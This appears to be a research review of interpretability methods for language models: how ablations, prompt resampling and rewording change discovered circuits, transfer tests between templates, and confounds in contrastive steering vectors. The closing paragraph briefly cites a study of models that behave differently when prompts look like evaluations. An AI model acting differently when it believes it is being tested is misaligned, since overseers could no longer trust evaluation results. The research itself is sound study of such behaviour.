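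The order of averaging and calculating percentages also affected the score. Suppose the full model has logit differences of 4 and 0.5 on two prompts, and the circuit has 3 and 1. Averaging first gives 2 / 2.25, or 89%. Calculating a percentage for each prompt first gives 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%. Wang and colleagues averaged first. Miller and colleagues found that calculating percentages first gave substantially higher scores, with a few individual prompts scoring in the tens of thousands of percent. These extreme scores probably come from prompts on which the full model barely prefers one name over the other, so the calculation divides by a number close to zero.

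A circuit for recalling which sport an athlete plays shows how a corrupted prompt can change the meaning of a failing score. The answer is always football, baseball or basketball, so guessing earns 33%. Replacing the whole model's activity with an average gives about the same score, because the average contains no information about the athlete. Replacing it with activity from a prompt about an athlete in a different sport gives 0%, because that activity supports a wrong answer. The circuit also scored 0% in this second test. This doesn't refute its creators' claim, because they only wanted to find where the model recalls the fact. But a complete circuit would have to work despite misleading information from the rest of the model, which is harder than working without that information.

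Miller and colleagues tested which choice is correct on tiny transformers whose true mechanism is known, because researchers build them directly from a written program. One of them computes the proportion of characters so far that are "x". One of its connections carries only the position of each character. Replacing this connection's activity with activity from another text changes nothing, because the positions are the same in every text. Setting the activity to zero removes the positions, and the model fails.

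Whether the connection belongs to the circuit therefore depends on whether the task includes working out the positions. An earlier evaluation of three automatic search methods counted the connection as part of the correct circuit, but the methods searched with activity from other texts and scored lower for missing it. When Miller and colleagues used the same kind of replacement to search for the circuit and to define the correct one, all three methods, two of them adapted to work on connections, recovered the circuit perfectly.

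They conclude that the choice of ablation helps to define the task. For indirect object identification, they suggest setting activity to zero if the circuit should include the mechanism that decides to output a name. Replacing activity with its average over similar sentences keeps that mechanism running and isolates the choice between names. This advice describes the two questions reasonably well, but zeros can disrupt later components, so the zero test may also find components that have little to do with names.

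### Moving the letter or moving the answer

Two corrupted prompts can have the same right answer and still test different things. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (Wong, Nouwen and Gatt, 2026) studies how models answer multiple-choice questions. Suppose the options are "(A) white" and "(B) grey", and white is correct. Exchanging the letters gives "(B) white" and "(A) grey", while exchanging the colours gives "(A) grey" and "(B) white". The right answer becomes B in both cases, but white moves to second place only when the colours are exchanged. A component that represents only the position of the right option therefore differs from the original prompt only in that case.

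Wong and colleagues patched the residual stream at the line break after an option, by which point the model has processed the whole option. They copied the activity there from the clean prompt to the line break after the option with the same letter in the corrupted prompt, then measured how much of the original answer's logit returned. The table shows the average normalised effect.

| Model | Letters exchanged | Contents exchanged |
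|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.94 | 0.18 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.72 | 0.91 |

Exchanging only the letters makes this activity look very important in both models, but exchanging the contents makes it look unimportant in Llama and even more important in Qwen. Wong and colleagues suggest that copying the whole residual stream into an option with different content creates a mismatch with the surrounding text, which disrupts Llama more than Qwen.

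They also shuffled the letters to separate two steps in answering the question. In an ordinary list, B is always the second option, so activity that predicts the answer B could represent either the letter or the position. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's activity, to predict the right option on ordinary lists, then tested it on lists with shuffled letters and the options in their original order.

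In the middle layers, just after the last option, the probe still identified the right option's position but not its new letter. In the late layers, close to the answer, it predicted the new letter but not the position. This suggests that the model first chooses an option and later finds its letter.

A probe can show that information is present, but not that the model uses it. Wong and colleagues therefore patched only the part of the model's activity that the probe reads. At the end of the options, this had almost no effect on the answer, whether they had exchanged the letters or the contents. The patch had a clear effect only at the end of the answer prompt, most strongly at the opening bracket just before the answer. The second step therefore has causal support, but the evidence for the first comes mainly from the probe. The model may store its choice in a form that the patch didn't fully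 replace, or the probe may be reading a by-product of the choice.

### How far circuits vary by chance

Two circuits can also differ because the tester happened to choose different prompts. Méloux and colleagues measured this variation for connections in GPT-2 small and two 1-billion-parameter versions of Llama-3.2.

They began with exact scores, which require a separate patched run for every connection. GPT-2 small has 32,491 connections when its heads and MLP layers are the components, so by their count, scoring them all takes about 65,000 runs for each pair of prompts. Because this takes so many runs, they calculated exact scores only for GPT-2 small on indirect object identification and the task with years. A connection's score typically had a standard deviation of about half its mean across prompt pairs. Each score is exact for its pair, so this variation isn't measurement error.

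Most searches use a faster estimate, such as edge attribution patching. This method calculates how steeply the output responds to a small change in a connection's activity, then multiplies that slope by the difference in activity between the two prompts. The estimate can be wrong if the response isn't linear. For many connections, the standard deviation of the estimated scores was larger than their mean, so estimation added more variation.

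Moderate variation in the scores can cause large variation in the circuit. Suppose a connection has an average score of 1 with a standard deviation of 0.5. Over 100 prompts, the standard error of the average is only 0.5 / √100 = 0.05. But if the search keeps only connections above 0.95, it will drop this one in about one in six samples of 100 prompts. Many connections close to the cut-off could therefore enter or leave the circuit even though their measured scores hardly change.

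Méloux and colleagues compared circuits using the Jaccard index, which is the number of connections two circuits share divided by the number in at least one of them. Two circuits with 20 connections each, 15 of them shared, have an index of 15/25, or 0.6.

They made 100 new sets of prompts by bootstrap resampling, drawing at random from the original prompts and allowing repeats. They also generated new prompts of the same kind and paraphrased the original ones. The published averages for resampling and new prompts include the subject-verb agreement task, but the average for paraphrasing doesn't, because that task's sentences were too simple to paraphrase. The table therefore also gives averages, calculated from the published results, over the five combinations of model and task that all three tests include. The circuit error is the share of prompts on which the circuit and the full model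 give different outputs.

| Change to the prompts | Published mean Jaccard index | Mean Jaccard index, same five cases | Mean circuit error, same five cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resampled from the original set | 0.561 | 0.43 | 0.38 |
| Newly generated | 0.790 | 0.75 | 0.16 |
| Paraphrased | 0.799 | 0.80 | 0.15 |

The comparison doesn't establish Méloux and colleagues' inference that the general mechanism is more robust to changes in the prompts' meaning than to sampling. Newly generated prompts also vary by chance, so they should produce some of the same variation as resampled ones. The sets of prompts may have differed in some other way, especially since the circuit error for Llama-3.2-1B on indirect object identification fell from 0.66 with resampled prompts to 0.15 with new ones.

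Results also varied widely between tasks, which the averages don't show. With resampled prompts, the search found the same circuit in GPT-2 small every time for subject-verb agreement, while the Llama models had indexes of only 0.39 and 0.34 for indirect object identification. These Llama circuits disagreed with the full model on about two thirds of the prompts. Their instability may be partly due to the search failing to find a working circuit, so it is weak evidence that the models have several equally good ones.

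### Changing the replacement or the amount of noise

Méloux and colleagues also kept the prompts fixed and changed the settings of the search. For the task with years on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a search that replaced activity with its average found a circuit with 28 connections. An otherwise identical search that used activity from the corrupted prompt found one with 16. Their Jaccard index of 0.571 equals 16/28, so all 16 connections were among the 28. The two circuits had almost the same error, 0.19 and 0.20.

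Using a separate average for each token position had a larger effect. The search found 33 connections, but only 14 of them were among the original 28, and the error rose to 0.41. Changing the replacement can therefore add connections to a circuit or produce a largely different circuit that works less well.

Combining changes reduced the overlap further. One search used corrupted activity and took the median score over the prompts instead of the sum. It found 10 connections, only 3 of them among the original 28, yet its error was again 0.20. The error alone is therefore no reason to prefer either circuit.

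In a separate experiment on GPT-2 small, the researchers corrupted prompts with random noise at nine strengths from 0.01 to 5. The circuits changed with the noise strength, and their overlap varied most at a strength of about 0.2. This fits the researchers' point that changing the amount of noise changes the experimental question.

They recommend that researchers who publish a circuit also publish how stable it is:

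1. Resample the prompts at least 100 times, repeat the whole search each time, and report the average Jaccard index and the variation in circuit error.
2. Report and justify the settings of the search, ideally with results for other reasonable settings.
3. Vary the corruption, for example by changing the strength of the noise, and report how the circuit changes.

They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average index under resampling is above 0.8. Only one of the eight combinations of model and task in their detailed results meets this standard. The index treats every connection as equally important, so a circuit with a fixed core and many changing minor connections could fail.

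### Different circuits with similar effects

Low overlap matters less if the tester only wants to change the model's behaviour. *CircuitSteer* (Saadatinia, Razmara and colleagues, 2026) finds circuits by comparing target prompts, such as toxic comments, with contrast prompts, such as harmless ones. The circuits' components are features from sparse autoencoders, separate networks trained to describe a model's activity with only a few active features at a time. The method connects two features in successive layers if both are active on the same prompt and represent similar directions in the residual stream.

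Each connection's score is how often it appears on the target prompts minus how often it appears on the contrast prompts. A connection found on 60% of toxic comments and 10% of harmless ones scores 0.5, while one found on 60% of both scores zero. In the test on emotions, the target is anger and the contrast is joy, so the method should discard connections that appear equally often with any strong emotion. If the contrast were unrelated text, some of those connections would probably remain.

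The method then averages the directions of the selected features in each layer to make a steering vector. Averaging can hide differences between circuits. On Gemma-2-2B, the 30 highest-scoring connections reduced the toxicity score by 0.229, and 179 connections reduced it by 0.244. The smaller set is part of the larger one, so their Jaccard index is only 30/179, or 0.17. However, the extra connections made the text less fluent.

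Saadatinia and colleagues also report that drawing new contrastive examples left both the steering vectors and their effect unchanged. This suggests that the result doesn't depend on the particular examples drawn, but it doesn't test whether another kind of contrast would give the same vectors.

### A new question or a noisy answer

Suppose a tester finds one circuit with swapped names and a different one with random noise. Repeating both searches with more prompts is one way to find out why the circuits differ. If they differ only because each search used too few prompts, they should become more alike. If the two corruptions trace different information, the difference will remain.

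A less demanding check is to repeat each search on several resampled sets. A Jaccard index of 0.5 between circuits from two kinds of corruption is little evidence of a difference if circuits from the same kind average 0.56, but strong evidence if they average 0.95. Most comparisons of corruption methods report only the overlap between methods, so the size of the chance variation is unknown.

A difference that remains after resampling has two possible explanations. The corruptions may test different parts of the model's computation, as when replacing the early names reveals the heads that copy a name and changing the repeated name reveals the heads that detect it. Or one corruption may disrupt the model, as noise seems to do in the case of the duplicate token head whose measured effect has the wrong sign. Resampling can't distinguish these explanations, because a disrupted model can give the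 same misleading result every time. The tester has to check whether the components still behave normally in the corrupted run, as Zhang and Nanda did when they examined where the heads attended.

Méloux and colleagues add that a model may contain several circuits that explain the same behaviour equally well, in which case even unlimited data would not single one out. The instability they measured is consistent with this possibility but doesn't prove it, because small samples and approximate scores can also produce instability.

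## Whether a reworded template reveals a different mechanism

Rewording a template can change the circuit that a search finds, even when the task stays the same. The model may compute the answer differently for each wording, or it may do the same computation every time while the search keeps different parts of it. Papers from 2026 disagree about which explanation is right.

The answer affects how widely a circuit can be used. If the model uses a different mechanism for each wording, a circuit found with 15 templates may not work on a sixteenth. If the search only kept different parts of one computation, circuits that look unrelated may all work on the same prompts.

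### Prompts with their own circuits

Some of the most detailed evidence for different computations concerns a single attention head in GPT-2 small. In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) traced a separate circuit for each indirect object prompt. They started from the components that directly favour the right name. For each attention head they reached, they looked for the earlier components whose output made the head attend to a particular token. They removed the most influential contributions until the attention fell below a threshold, then repeated the process for the heads that supplied them. The method needs only one run on one prompt, so the choice of corrupted prompt can't explain why two of these circuits differ.

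The prompts combined 15 wordings with two name orders. The correct answer is the first person mentioned (Justin) in "While Justin and Daniel were working at the house, Daniel gave a snack to" and the second (Kelly) in "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to". GPT-2 small's circuits fell into two groups by name order, and the wording made no clear difference within each group. The circuits of Pythia-160M, a model of similar size, formed many smaller groups based on wording.

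One of GPT-2 small's name mover heads, head 9 in layer 9, copies the right name in both orders but relies on different signals in each. Franco and colleagues compared the signals this head received in the most typical circuit from each group and found that the two sets pointed in partly opposite directions. When the right name comes second, four earlier heads seem to mark it as the second item in a pair, and the name mover head responds to that mark. When the right name comes first, the head seems to rely on more general signs of repeated or parallel structure.

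A language model wrote these descriptions of the signals, and Franco and colleagues treat them as suggestive. The measured difference between the signals doesn't depend on the descriptions. But changing the name order also changes the position of the answer, so it isn't only a rewording. The Pythia-160M result addresses the question more directly, because that model's circuits changed with the wording itself.

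Translation changes the wording much more. Franco and colleagues also traced circuits in mGPT, a multilingual model, for prompts in English, Spanish, French and Portuguese. The circuits grouped first by name order and then by language. The model used many of the same components in every language, but some of the signals between those components were specific to one language.

Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, conclude more broadly that circuits depend on the template. They took 1,000 sentences from several templates for the same task, scored every connection separately for each sentence, and kept the highest-scoring connections as that sentence's circuit. For subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small, the templates fell into two groups, with circuits overlapping substantially within each group and hardly at all between them. They also report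 this dependence on the template for indirect object identification and the task with years, and in Pythia-160M as well as GPT-2 small.

They infer that models contain redundant algorithms, in effect a different one for each template. They doubt that anyone can find a complete circuit for a task, or reliably predict how changing a circuit will affect unfamiliar wordings, because people can express a task in endless ways. They also tested models trained to have most of their weights at zero, to see whether having fewer working parts would force the templates to share a circuit. The circuits for different templates overlapped more in these models, but so did the circuits for unrelated tasks, so the increase may mean only that each part of the model serves more purposes.

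The high overlap within each group makes chance an unlikely explanation for the near-zero overlap between groups, since noise in the single-sentence circuits would have lowered both. But these overlaps don't show that the two sets of connections compute the answer differently. Wu and colleagues describe using a circuit found on one sentence to promote plural verbs in another, where it promoted singular verbs instead. This is direct evidence that a circuit can fail on a new sentence, but one case can't show how often this happens.

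Wu and colleagues also cite Méloux and colleagues for the claim that paraphrasing can produce dramatically different circuits, but in the current version of that paper, the average overlap for paraphrases is about 0.80. The citation is to a 2025 version with a slightly different title, and the results may have changed since. The current abstract still includes a warning that small changes to the input data or search settings give "vastly different circuits", but this fits the resampling results better than the paraphrasing results.

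Both findings could also be correct. Méloux and colleagues combined each connection's scores over a whole set of prompts before choosing a circuit, which can hide differences between individual sentences, whereas Wu and colleagues chose a circuit for each sentence. The near-zero overlap they found comes from subject-verb agreement, the one task that Méloux and colleagues did not paraphrase.

### Why overlap cannot settle the question

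Two circuits for the same task can share few connections even when the prompts stay the same. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, searched GPT-2 for a circuit for indirect object identification, then repeated the search with a penalty for reusing connections from the first circuit. Each circuit had to do the task with every other connection set to zero. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections out of about 32,500 and shared only 96 (Jaccard index 0.041). Two random selections of the same sizes would share about 46. Both circuits still ranked the right name above the wrong one on every test prompt.

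Chen and colleagues conclude that one model can have several mechanisms for the same task. They distinguish this from backup heads, which take over only after an experimenter disables the main ones. But the two mechanisms may not be independent, because removing the first circuit lowers accuracy to 46.2%, about the level of guessing, even though 1,193 of the second circuit's connections remain. The 96 shared connections may be essential, or other parts of the model may interfere when the first circuit is missing. The experiment shows that two nearly separate sets of connections can each do the task in isolation, but this is limited evidence that the full model uses them as separate mechanisms.

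If circuits for the same prompts can overlap by only 4%, near-zero overlap between templates still doesn't prove Wu and colleagues' conclusion that the model computes differently. However, Chen and colleagues had to penalise overlap to get such different circuits. Wu and colleagues found near-zero overlap without that penalty, which still needs an explanation.

High overlap can also be misleading. The two typical circuits that Franco and colleagues compared share a name mover head, but the head receives different signals in each, so a comparison that listed only the heads would not show the difference.

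### Running a circuit on another template

A cross-condition transfer test checks what a circuit does instead of which connections it contains. The test for two templates has four steps:

1. Find circuit A using prompts from template 1 and circuit B using prompts from template 2.
2. Test each circuit on new prompts from its own template, to confirm that it works there.
3. Run circuit A on the new prompts from template 2, replacing the activity outside the circuit, and compare its score with circuit B's score on the same prompts.
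4. Do the same with the templates exchanged.

The shortfall is how much worse the borrowed circuit does than the template's own circuit:

shortfall of A on template 2 = (score of B on template 2) − (score of A on template 2)

If circuit B scores 0.85 on template 2 and circuit A scores 0.80, the shortfall is 0.05. The tester should compare the two circuits on the same prompts because one template may be harder than the other. If A scored 0.95 on template 1, most of its 0.15 drop on template 2 could be due to the harder template. The tester also needs to estimate chance variation, since a shortfall of 0.05 means little if scores often vary by that much.

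In *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) ran this test on 136 pairs of task variants in GPT-2 small, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The variants differed in syntax (such as active or passive), complexity (such as two people or three) or subject matter (such as names or single letters). They found each circuit with integrated gradients, a version of edge attribution patching that measures the slope at several points between the two prompts. They counted a transfer as a failure only if the shortfall exceeded the variation from resampling the test prompts.

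| Task | Transfer in both directions | In one direction only | In neither direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object identification | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Finding which object is in a box | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Completing a repeated sequence | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

The totals mostly reflect the task with boxes, which accounts for 101 of the 136 pairs. Its prompts state which box holds each object, such as a key in box D and a rose in box C, and end with an unfinished sentence about the contents of one box. Some variants differ in which object the prompt asks about. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a circuit found on questions about the first object had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions but only 0.27 on questions about the eighth.

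The seven pairs that failed in both directions are the strongest evidence for different mechanisms, because neither circuit explains the model's behaviour on the other variant. One-way transfer is harder to interpret. Rai and colleagues suggest that one mechanism may contain the other, or that two distinct mechanisms may partly overlap. The circuit search itself may also have caused some failures. Resampling the test prompts shows how much a circuit's score varies, but not how much the circuit would change if the search used new prompts.

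The overlap between two circuits was a poor predictor of whether each would work on the other's prompts. The median overlap (Jaccard index) was 0.54 for pairs that transferred in both directions, 0.55 for pairs that transferred in only one, and 0.45 for pairs that transferred in neither.

Rai and colleagues also tried to separate the variants without using their labels. They grouped prompts with similar connection scores and found a circuit for each group. For all seven pairs that failed in both directions, the method put most prompts from the two variants into different groups. In four of those pairs, circuits from different groups clearly worked on different variants, but with random groups this happened in only two. For the other 129 pairs, the method was not consistently better than random grouping.

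### When a successful transfer misleads

A circuit can work on two kinds of prompt because it contains two mechanisms. Rai and colleagues showed this by searching for one circuit on a mixture of addition problems and box questions. The table gives the faithfulness of three circuits found in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, each limited to the top 5% of the model's connections.

| Prompts used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on box questions |
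|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Box questions only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The circuits found on one task fail on the other, so the tasks seem to use different mechanisms. The mixed circuit works on both, but its connections also suggest that the mechanisms differ. Of these connections, 28% appear in both the addition circuit and the box circuit, 15% appear only in the addition circuit, and 55% appear only in the box circuit. A tester who saw only the mixed circuit's scores might instead conclude that one mechanism does both tasks.

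Researchers often search for a circuit using several templates at once, so a circuit that works on all of them may combine different mechanisms. This is less of a concern when they search with two templates separately and each resulting circuit also works on the other template, because nothing in either search favoured including a separate mechanism for the other template's prompts.

### Different circuits that do the same job

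Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* that the search itself can produce differences that look like different mechanisms. They kept the template fixed and changed only how common its words were. Each prompt contains five random words, a target word, ten unrelated words and the first five words again. The model has to continue with the target, which it can do by copying. The corrupted prompt replaces the repeated five words with other random words, so there is no repetition to follow.

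Four conditions each drew words from a different frequency band, based on how often the words appear in the models' training text, and a fifth drew words from all four bands. Bayat Makou and colleagues used only lowercase words and gave every band the same mix of word lengths. They searched for a circuit three times in each condition, with new words each time, in each of five Pythia models with between 70 million and 1.4 billion parameters, which produced 75 circuits.

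The circuits were found with ACDC, which tests connections one at a time and removes those whose replacement barely changes the output. The table compares the overlap between circuits with how well each circuit works on the other conditions.

| Model | Overlap within a condition | Overlap between conditions | Accuracy on own condition | Accuracy on other conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.795 | 0.763 | 42% | 39% |
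| Pythia-160M | 0.589 | 0.557 | 92% | 90% |
| Pythia-410M | 0.446 | 0.430 | 96% | 95% |
| Pythia-1B | 0.478 | 0.465 | 93% | 90% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 | 88% | 86% |

In the largest model, circuits from different conditions had an overlap of only 0.366, but switching conditions lowered accuracy by just two percentage points. Repeating the search within one condition changed the circuit almost as much as changing the condition did. Word frequency had a small, statistically reliable effect on which connections the search kept, but most of the variation was not specific to frequency.

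Bayat Makou and colleagues call this phantom specialization. They attribute it to the model having several routes to the answer, as in an OR gate, where a slight change in the data can determine which route the search removes first. In the four larger models, the connections that appeared in at least three of the five conditions alone recovered nearly all of the circuits' accuracy.

Bayat Makou and colleagues also tested whether the connections specific to one band help that band most. When they added these connections to the core shared by all five conditions, accuracy on the other conditions rose 81% to 97% as much as on the band's own prompts. But in every model, the increase on the band's own prompts equals the whole gap between the core and the full circuit, and the researchers attribute almost none of that gap to connections found in only one condition. The test may therefore have added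 every connection outside the core, including some that several conditions share and that would help all of them. The accuracies in the table don't have this problem because they come from running complete circuits.

In another test, which did not use circuits, Bayat Makou and colleagues copied the residual stream at the final position from a prompt in one band into a prompt in another. In the four larger models, the output changed to the first prompt's target at least 94% of the time, and using different bands made almost no difference. This worked best in the later layers, so it shows that the models represent the retrieved answer in the same way across bands. It is weaker evidence that they retrieve it by the same steps.

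Some differences between bands remained. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits found with rarer words scored 92.1% on prompts with common words, while circuits found with common words scored 71.7% on prompts with rarer ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this gap to circuit size, since the circuits for rarer words were larger and contained most of the connections in the others. The models also reached the answer in later layers when the words were rare. The models may use the same mechanism for every band, but not in exactly the same way.

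### Could the test have found a real difference?

A test that never finds different mechanisms can't show whether they exist. Bayat Makou and colleagues therefore trained ten tiny transformers on a task with two rules. The first token determines which rule applies. Under one rule, the model has to copy a token from the prompt. Under the other, it has to give the answer it memorised for a query token during training and ignore the rest of the prompt.

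Seven of the models learned both rules. In six of these, disabling most of the attention heads damaged only the copying, and disabling most of the MLP layers damaged only the memorised answers. This test, which the researchers ran before searching for any circuits, confirmed that the rules used different components.

The transfer test detected the difference in all six models. Circuits from repeated searches for the same rule had an average overlap of 0.79 and worked equally well on each other's prompts. Circuits for different rules had an overlap of 0.21, and their accuracy fell from 99.9% on their own rule to 57.7% on the other. Choosing at random between the two rules' answers would give 50%.

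The control shows that the method can detect a large difference in a model built to have one. Attention heads and MLP layers are easy to tell apart, so the method might miss a subtler difference in an ordinary language model. Each circuit also includes or excludes a connection at all token positions together. If two conditions use the same connection at different positions, the circuits can transfer between them even though the computations differ.

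Bayat Makou and colleagues did not vary the wording, so their study doesn't directly test whether rewording changes the mechanism. In their closest test, run only on Pythia-160M, they removed the ten unrelated words from the copying prompts. The circuits for the long and short versions had an overlap of 0.539 but kept about 97% of their accuracy when run on each other's prompts. This is evidence that changing a template's length doesn't necessarily require a new mechanism, at least for copying.

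### Connections or whole components

The result of a transfer test also depends on what the tester replaces outside the circuit. Suppose a head sends its output to ten later components, and the search keeps only one of those connections. Edge-level evaluation keeps the clean activity on that connection and replaces the activity on the other nine. Source-level evaluation keeps the clean activity on all ten because the head is part of the circuit.

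Source-level evaluation therefore includes connections that the search rejected. For the core shared by all five conditions in Pythia-1.4B, Bayat Makou and colleagues measured about 12% accuracy at edge level and 97% at source level. The core contains nearly all the components needed for the task but too few of the connections between them. In Pythia-70M, the difference in accuracy between the two levels was only 22 percentage points.

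Source-level evaluation can make a transfer test far too easy. If two circuits use the same heads but entirely different connections between those heads, it runs the same connections for both. The circuits then get identical scores on every prompt, so the test can't show whether the connections chosen for each circuit work equally well.

Miller and colleagues' retest of the circuit for indirect object identification showed that source-level scores aren't always higher than edge-level scores. Some of the extra connections probably lowered the logit difference in that test. The edge-level score suits a claim about particular connections, and the source-level score suits a claim about which heads take part.

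### Which results conflict

Many of the findings are compatible because the researchers tested different tasks and changed different things. Rai and colleagues included a task much like the copying task, completing a repeated sequence, and all nine of its pairs transferred in both directions. This agrees with Bayat Makou and colleagues. Most of the failures in both directions came from indirect object identification, the task in which Franco and colleagues found a head reading different signals. Models may therefore rely on one mechanism across many prompts when copying but not when choosing between names.

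The same task can also give different results when the variants differ. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that circuits for subject-verb agreement transferred well between nouns of different frequency in all five Pythia models. Only the Pythia-410M circuits had a statistically reliable advantage on their own frequency band, of just 1.9 percentage points. Wu and colleagues studied the same task, mainly in GPT-2 small, but changed the template. A model could easily use one mechanism for both common and rare nouns in the same sentence structure and another for a different structure.

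Transfer doesn't rule out the kind of difference Franco and colleagues describe. When a circuit keeps a connection, that connection carries whatever activity the new prompt produces, so a circuit could work in both name orders even though the name mover head reads different signals in each. The mechanism is the same across the two orders at the level of heads and connections, but different at the level of the information they carry.

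Wu and colleagues infer redundant algorithms from low overlap, but Bayat Makou and colleagues show that circuits with low overlap can be interchangeable. This weakens the inference without showing that the conclusion is false. The explanation based on removing connections in sequence also doesn't fit Wu and colleagues' method, which scores every connection separately. Two active redundant routes could both score highly, so they needn't produce near-zero overlap.

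An edge-level transfer test between the two groups of agreement templates would help resolve the conflict. If each group's circuit worked on the other's sentences, the low overlap would be weak evidence for separate algorithms. If neither did, but circuits from repeated searches within each group transferred well, the case for different mechanisms would be much stronger.

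## Directions computed from contrastive pairs

Contrastive pairs can produce a direction in a model's activations for a trait such as politeness, as well as the list of components that a circuit search produces. Researchers use the direction as a steering vector, or as a probe by measuring how far the activations on a new prompt lie along it. The direction contains everything that differed consistently between the two sides of the pairs, whether or not it is part of the trait.

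### The mean difference

Riedler, Antonelli and colleagues (2026), in *AMBISTEER*, write the usual calculation as:

v = (1/N) Σ (hᵢ⁺ − hᵢ⁻)

N is the number of pairs. For pair i, hᵢ⁺ is the model's activity at a chosen layer on the text that shows the trait, and hᵢ⁻ is its activity on the text that doesn't. Steering replaces the activity h at that layer with h + αv. α sets the strength, and a negative α pushes the model away from the trait.

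Subtraction cancels any feature that both texts in a pair share, such as the topic. Averaging over many pairs tends to cancel features that vary at random between the two sides, but it does not reduce a feature that always accompanies the trait, as any template confound does.

The common methods differ in how they treat random variation. According to *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026), Activation Addition subtracts the model's activity on one prompt from its activity on another, so random variation doesn't average out. Contrastive Activation Addition (CAA) takes the mean difference over many pairs. Representation Engineering collects the differences and extracts their first principal component, the direction that accounts for most of their variation. None of these methods can separate a trait from a feature that always comes with it.

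### A worked example

Suppose a model's activity consists of only two numbers. A trait, such as politeness, adds (2, 0) to it, and a format, such as a bulleted list, adds (0, 3). All the positive prompts have the trait and none of the negative ones do. The steering vector is then

v = (2, 0) + (p⁺ − p⁻) × (0, 3)

where p⁺ and p⁻ are the shares of positive and negative prompts that have the format. The last column of the table gives the cosine between v and the trait direction. A cosine of 1 means that two vectors point the same way, 0 that they are at right angles, and −1 that they point in opposite ways.

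| Positive prompts with the format | Negative prompts with the format | Vector | Cosine with the trait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | (2, 3) | 0.55 |
| 75% | 25% | (2, 1.5) | 0.80 |
| 50% | 50% | (2, 0) | 1.00 |

In the first row, the cosine is 2 / √(2² + 3²) = 0.55, so the vector points more towards the format than towards the trait. Tossing a coin to choose each prompt's format only approximates the last row. With 50 pairs, p⁺ − p⁻ typically differs from zero by about 0.1, which leaves a format component of about 0.3 in the vector. Giving both prompts in each pair the same format removes this component exactly.

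The consequences are worse for a probe. To score a prompt, the tester multiplies each number in its activity by the matching number in the vector and adds the results. With the vector (2, 3), the original positive prompts score 13 and the negative ones score 0, so a cut-off of 6.5, halfway between them, classifies them all correctly. But the probe wrongly flags a new prompt with the format and no trait, which scores 3 × 3 = 9, and misses one with the trait and no format, which scores 2 × 2 = 4.

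A cosine of 0.8 doesn't prevent these errors. With the vector (2, 1.5), the prompt that lacks the trait scores 4.5 and the prompt that has it scores 4. The cut-off halfway between the averages for the two sides is 4.25, so the probe still misclassifies both prompts.

### What different kinds of pair confound

Real pairs have many features that could play the part of the format. The table compares four common sources.

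| Source of the contrast | What stays the same | What may change with the trait |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice answers | The question and both options | The answer letter, unless the tester balances it |
| Free-text answers | The question | Length, wording, tone and author |
| Opposite system prompts | The user's question | The words of the instruction and the model's reaction to them |
| Unpaired sets of texts | Nothing in particular | Topic, source, length and layout |

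Riedler and colleagues compared the free-text and multiple-choice methods on models that answer questions about images. They wanted a model to recognise when a question such as "What is the man holding?" could refer to several people, and either ask which one or answer for each. In the free-text version, each pair used the same question, followed by a response of this kind in the positive example and a response about a single person in the negative one. The positive responses came from published datasets, while another model, Qwen3-8B, generated the negative ones. The responses therefore differed in source as well as behaviour, and Riedler and colleagues acknowledge that patterns in Qwen's writing could have influenced the vector.

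In the multiple-choice version, both responses appear as options in both prompts, and only the final answer letter differs. The contrast is cleaner, but the vector is computed while the model chooses a letter and has to work while it writes sentences. Riedler and colleagues put the desired response under A and B about equally often. In the layers they steered, the vector distinguished the two behaviours with at least 99.2% accuracy and the two letters with at most 50.2%, no better than guessing.

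The multiple-choice contrast, which was cleaner, steered free-text answers more consistently than the free-text contrast did, despite the change of format, but neither was reliable alone. In one dataset, Qwen3-VL asked for clarification on 3% of ambiguous questions with the multiple-choice vector alone, 44% with a prompt telling it to ask, and 92% with both. The change of format can't fully explain why the multiple-choice vector was unreliable alone, because the free-text vectors were too.

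When the answer letters aren't balanced across meanings, the vector can carry the letter instead of the meaning. Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, built vectors from NormBank, a dataset that labels behaviour in a given setting as taboo, normal or expected. They recorded the model's activity just before it produced the answer letter, and A always meant taboo, B normal and C expected. A vector from "taboo" to "expected" was therefore also a vector from A to C.

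They then kept each vector fixed and reassigned the letters. With A for expected, B for taboo and C for normal, the vectors still raised the original target letter's score relative to its rival by 3.00 on a log-likelihood scale, while the target meaning's score relative to its rival fell by 0.33. The effect on the letter was larger than the effect on the meaning under all five reassignments. A component with 15.4% of the vector's squared length produced 96.3% of the letter effect. The rest of the vector has a cosine of about 0.92 with the whole, so a confound can produce much of a direction's measured effect even when it makes up only a small part of that direction.

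The result depended on the task. Vectors from a dataset about whether one sentence implies another also followed the answer letter overall, although those from one of the four models, a Qwen model, followed the meaning. Vectors from a dataset about good and bad actions mostly followed the meaning. Gao and colleagues also found that multiple-choice scores and free-text answers could lead to different conclusions about whether steering worked.

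Contrastive pairs made from opposite system prompts don't need answer letters, but the two instructions may not be exact opposites. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) counts how often a model outputs a marker that is sensitive to whether the prompt looks like a test. Telling the model that the scenario was not an evaluation reduced the marker's frequency to nearly zero on every dataset. Telling it that the scenario was a deployment had a much weaker effect, perhaps because deployment doesn't rule out evaluation, since a company can also evaluate a model that is already in use.

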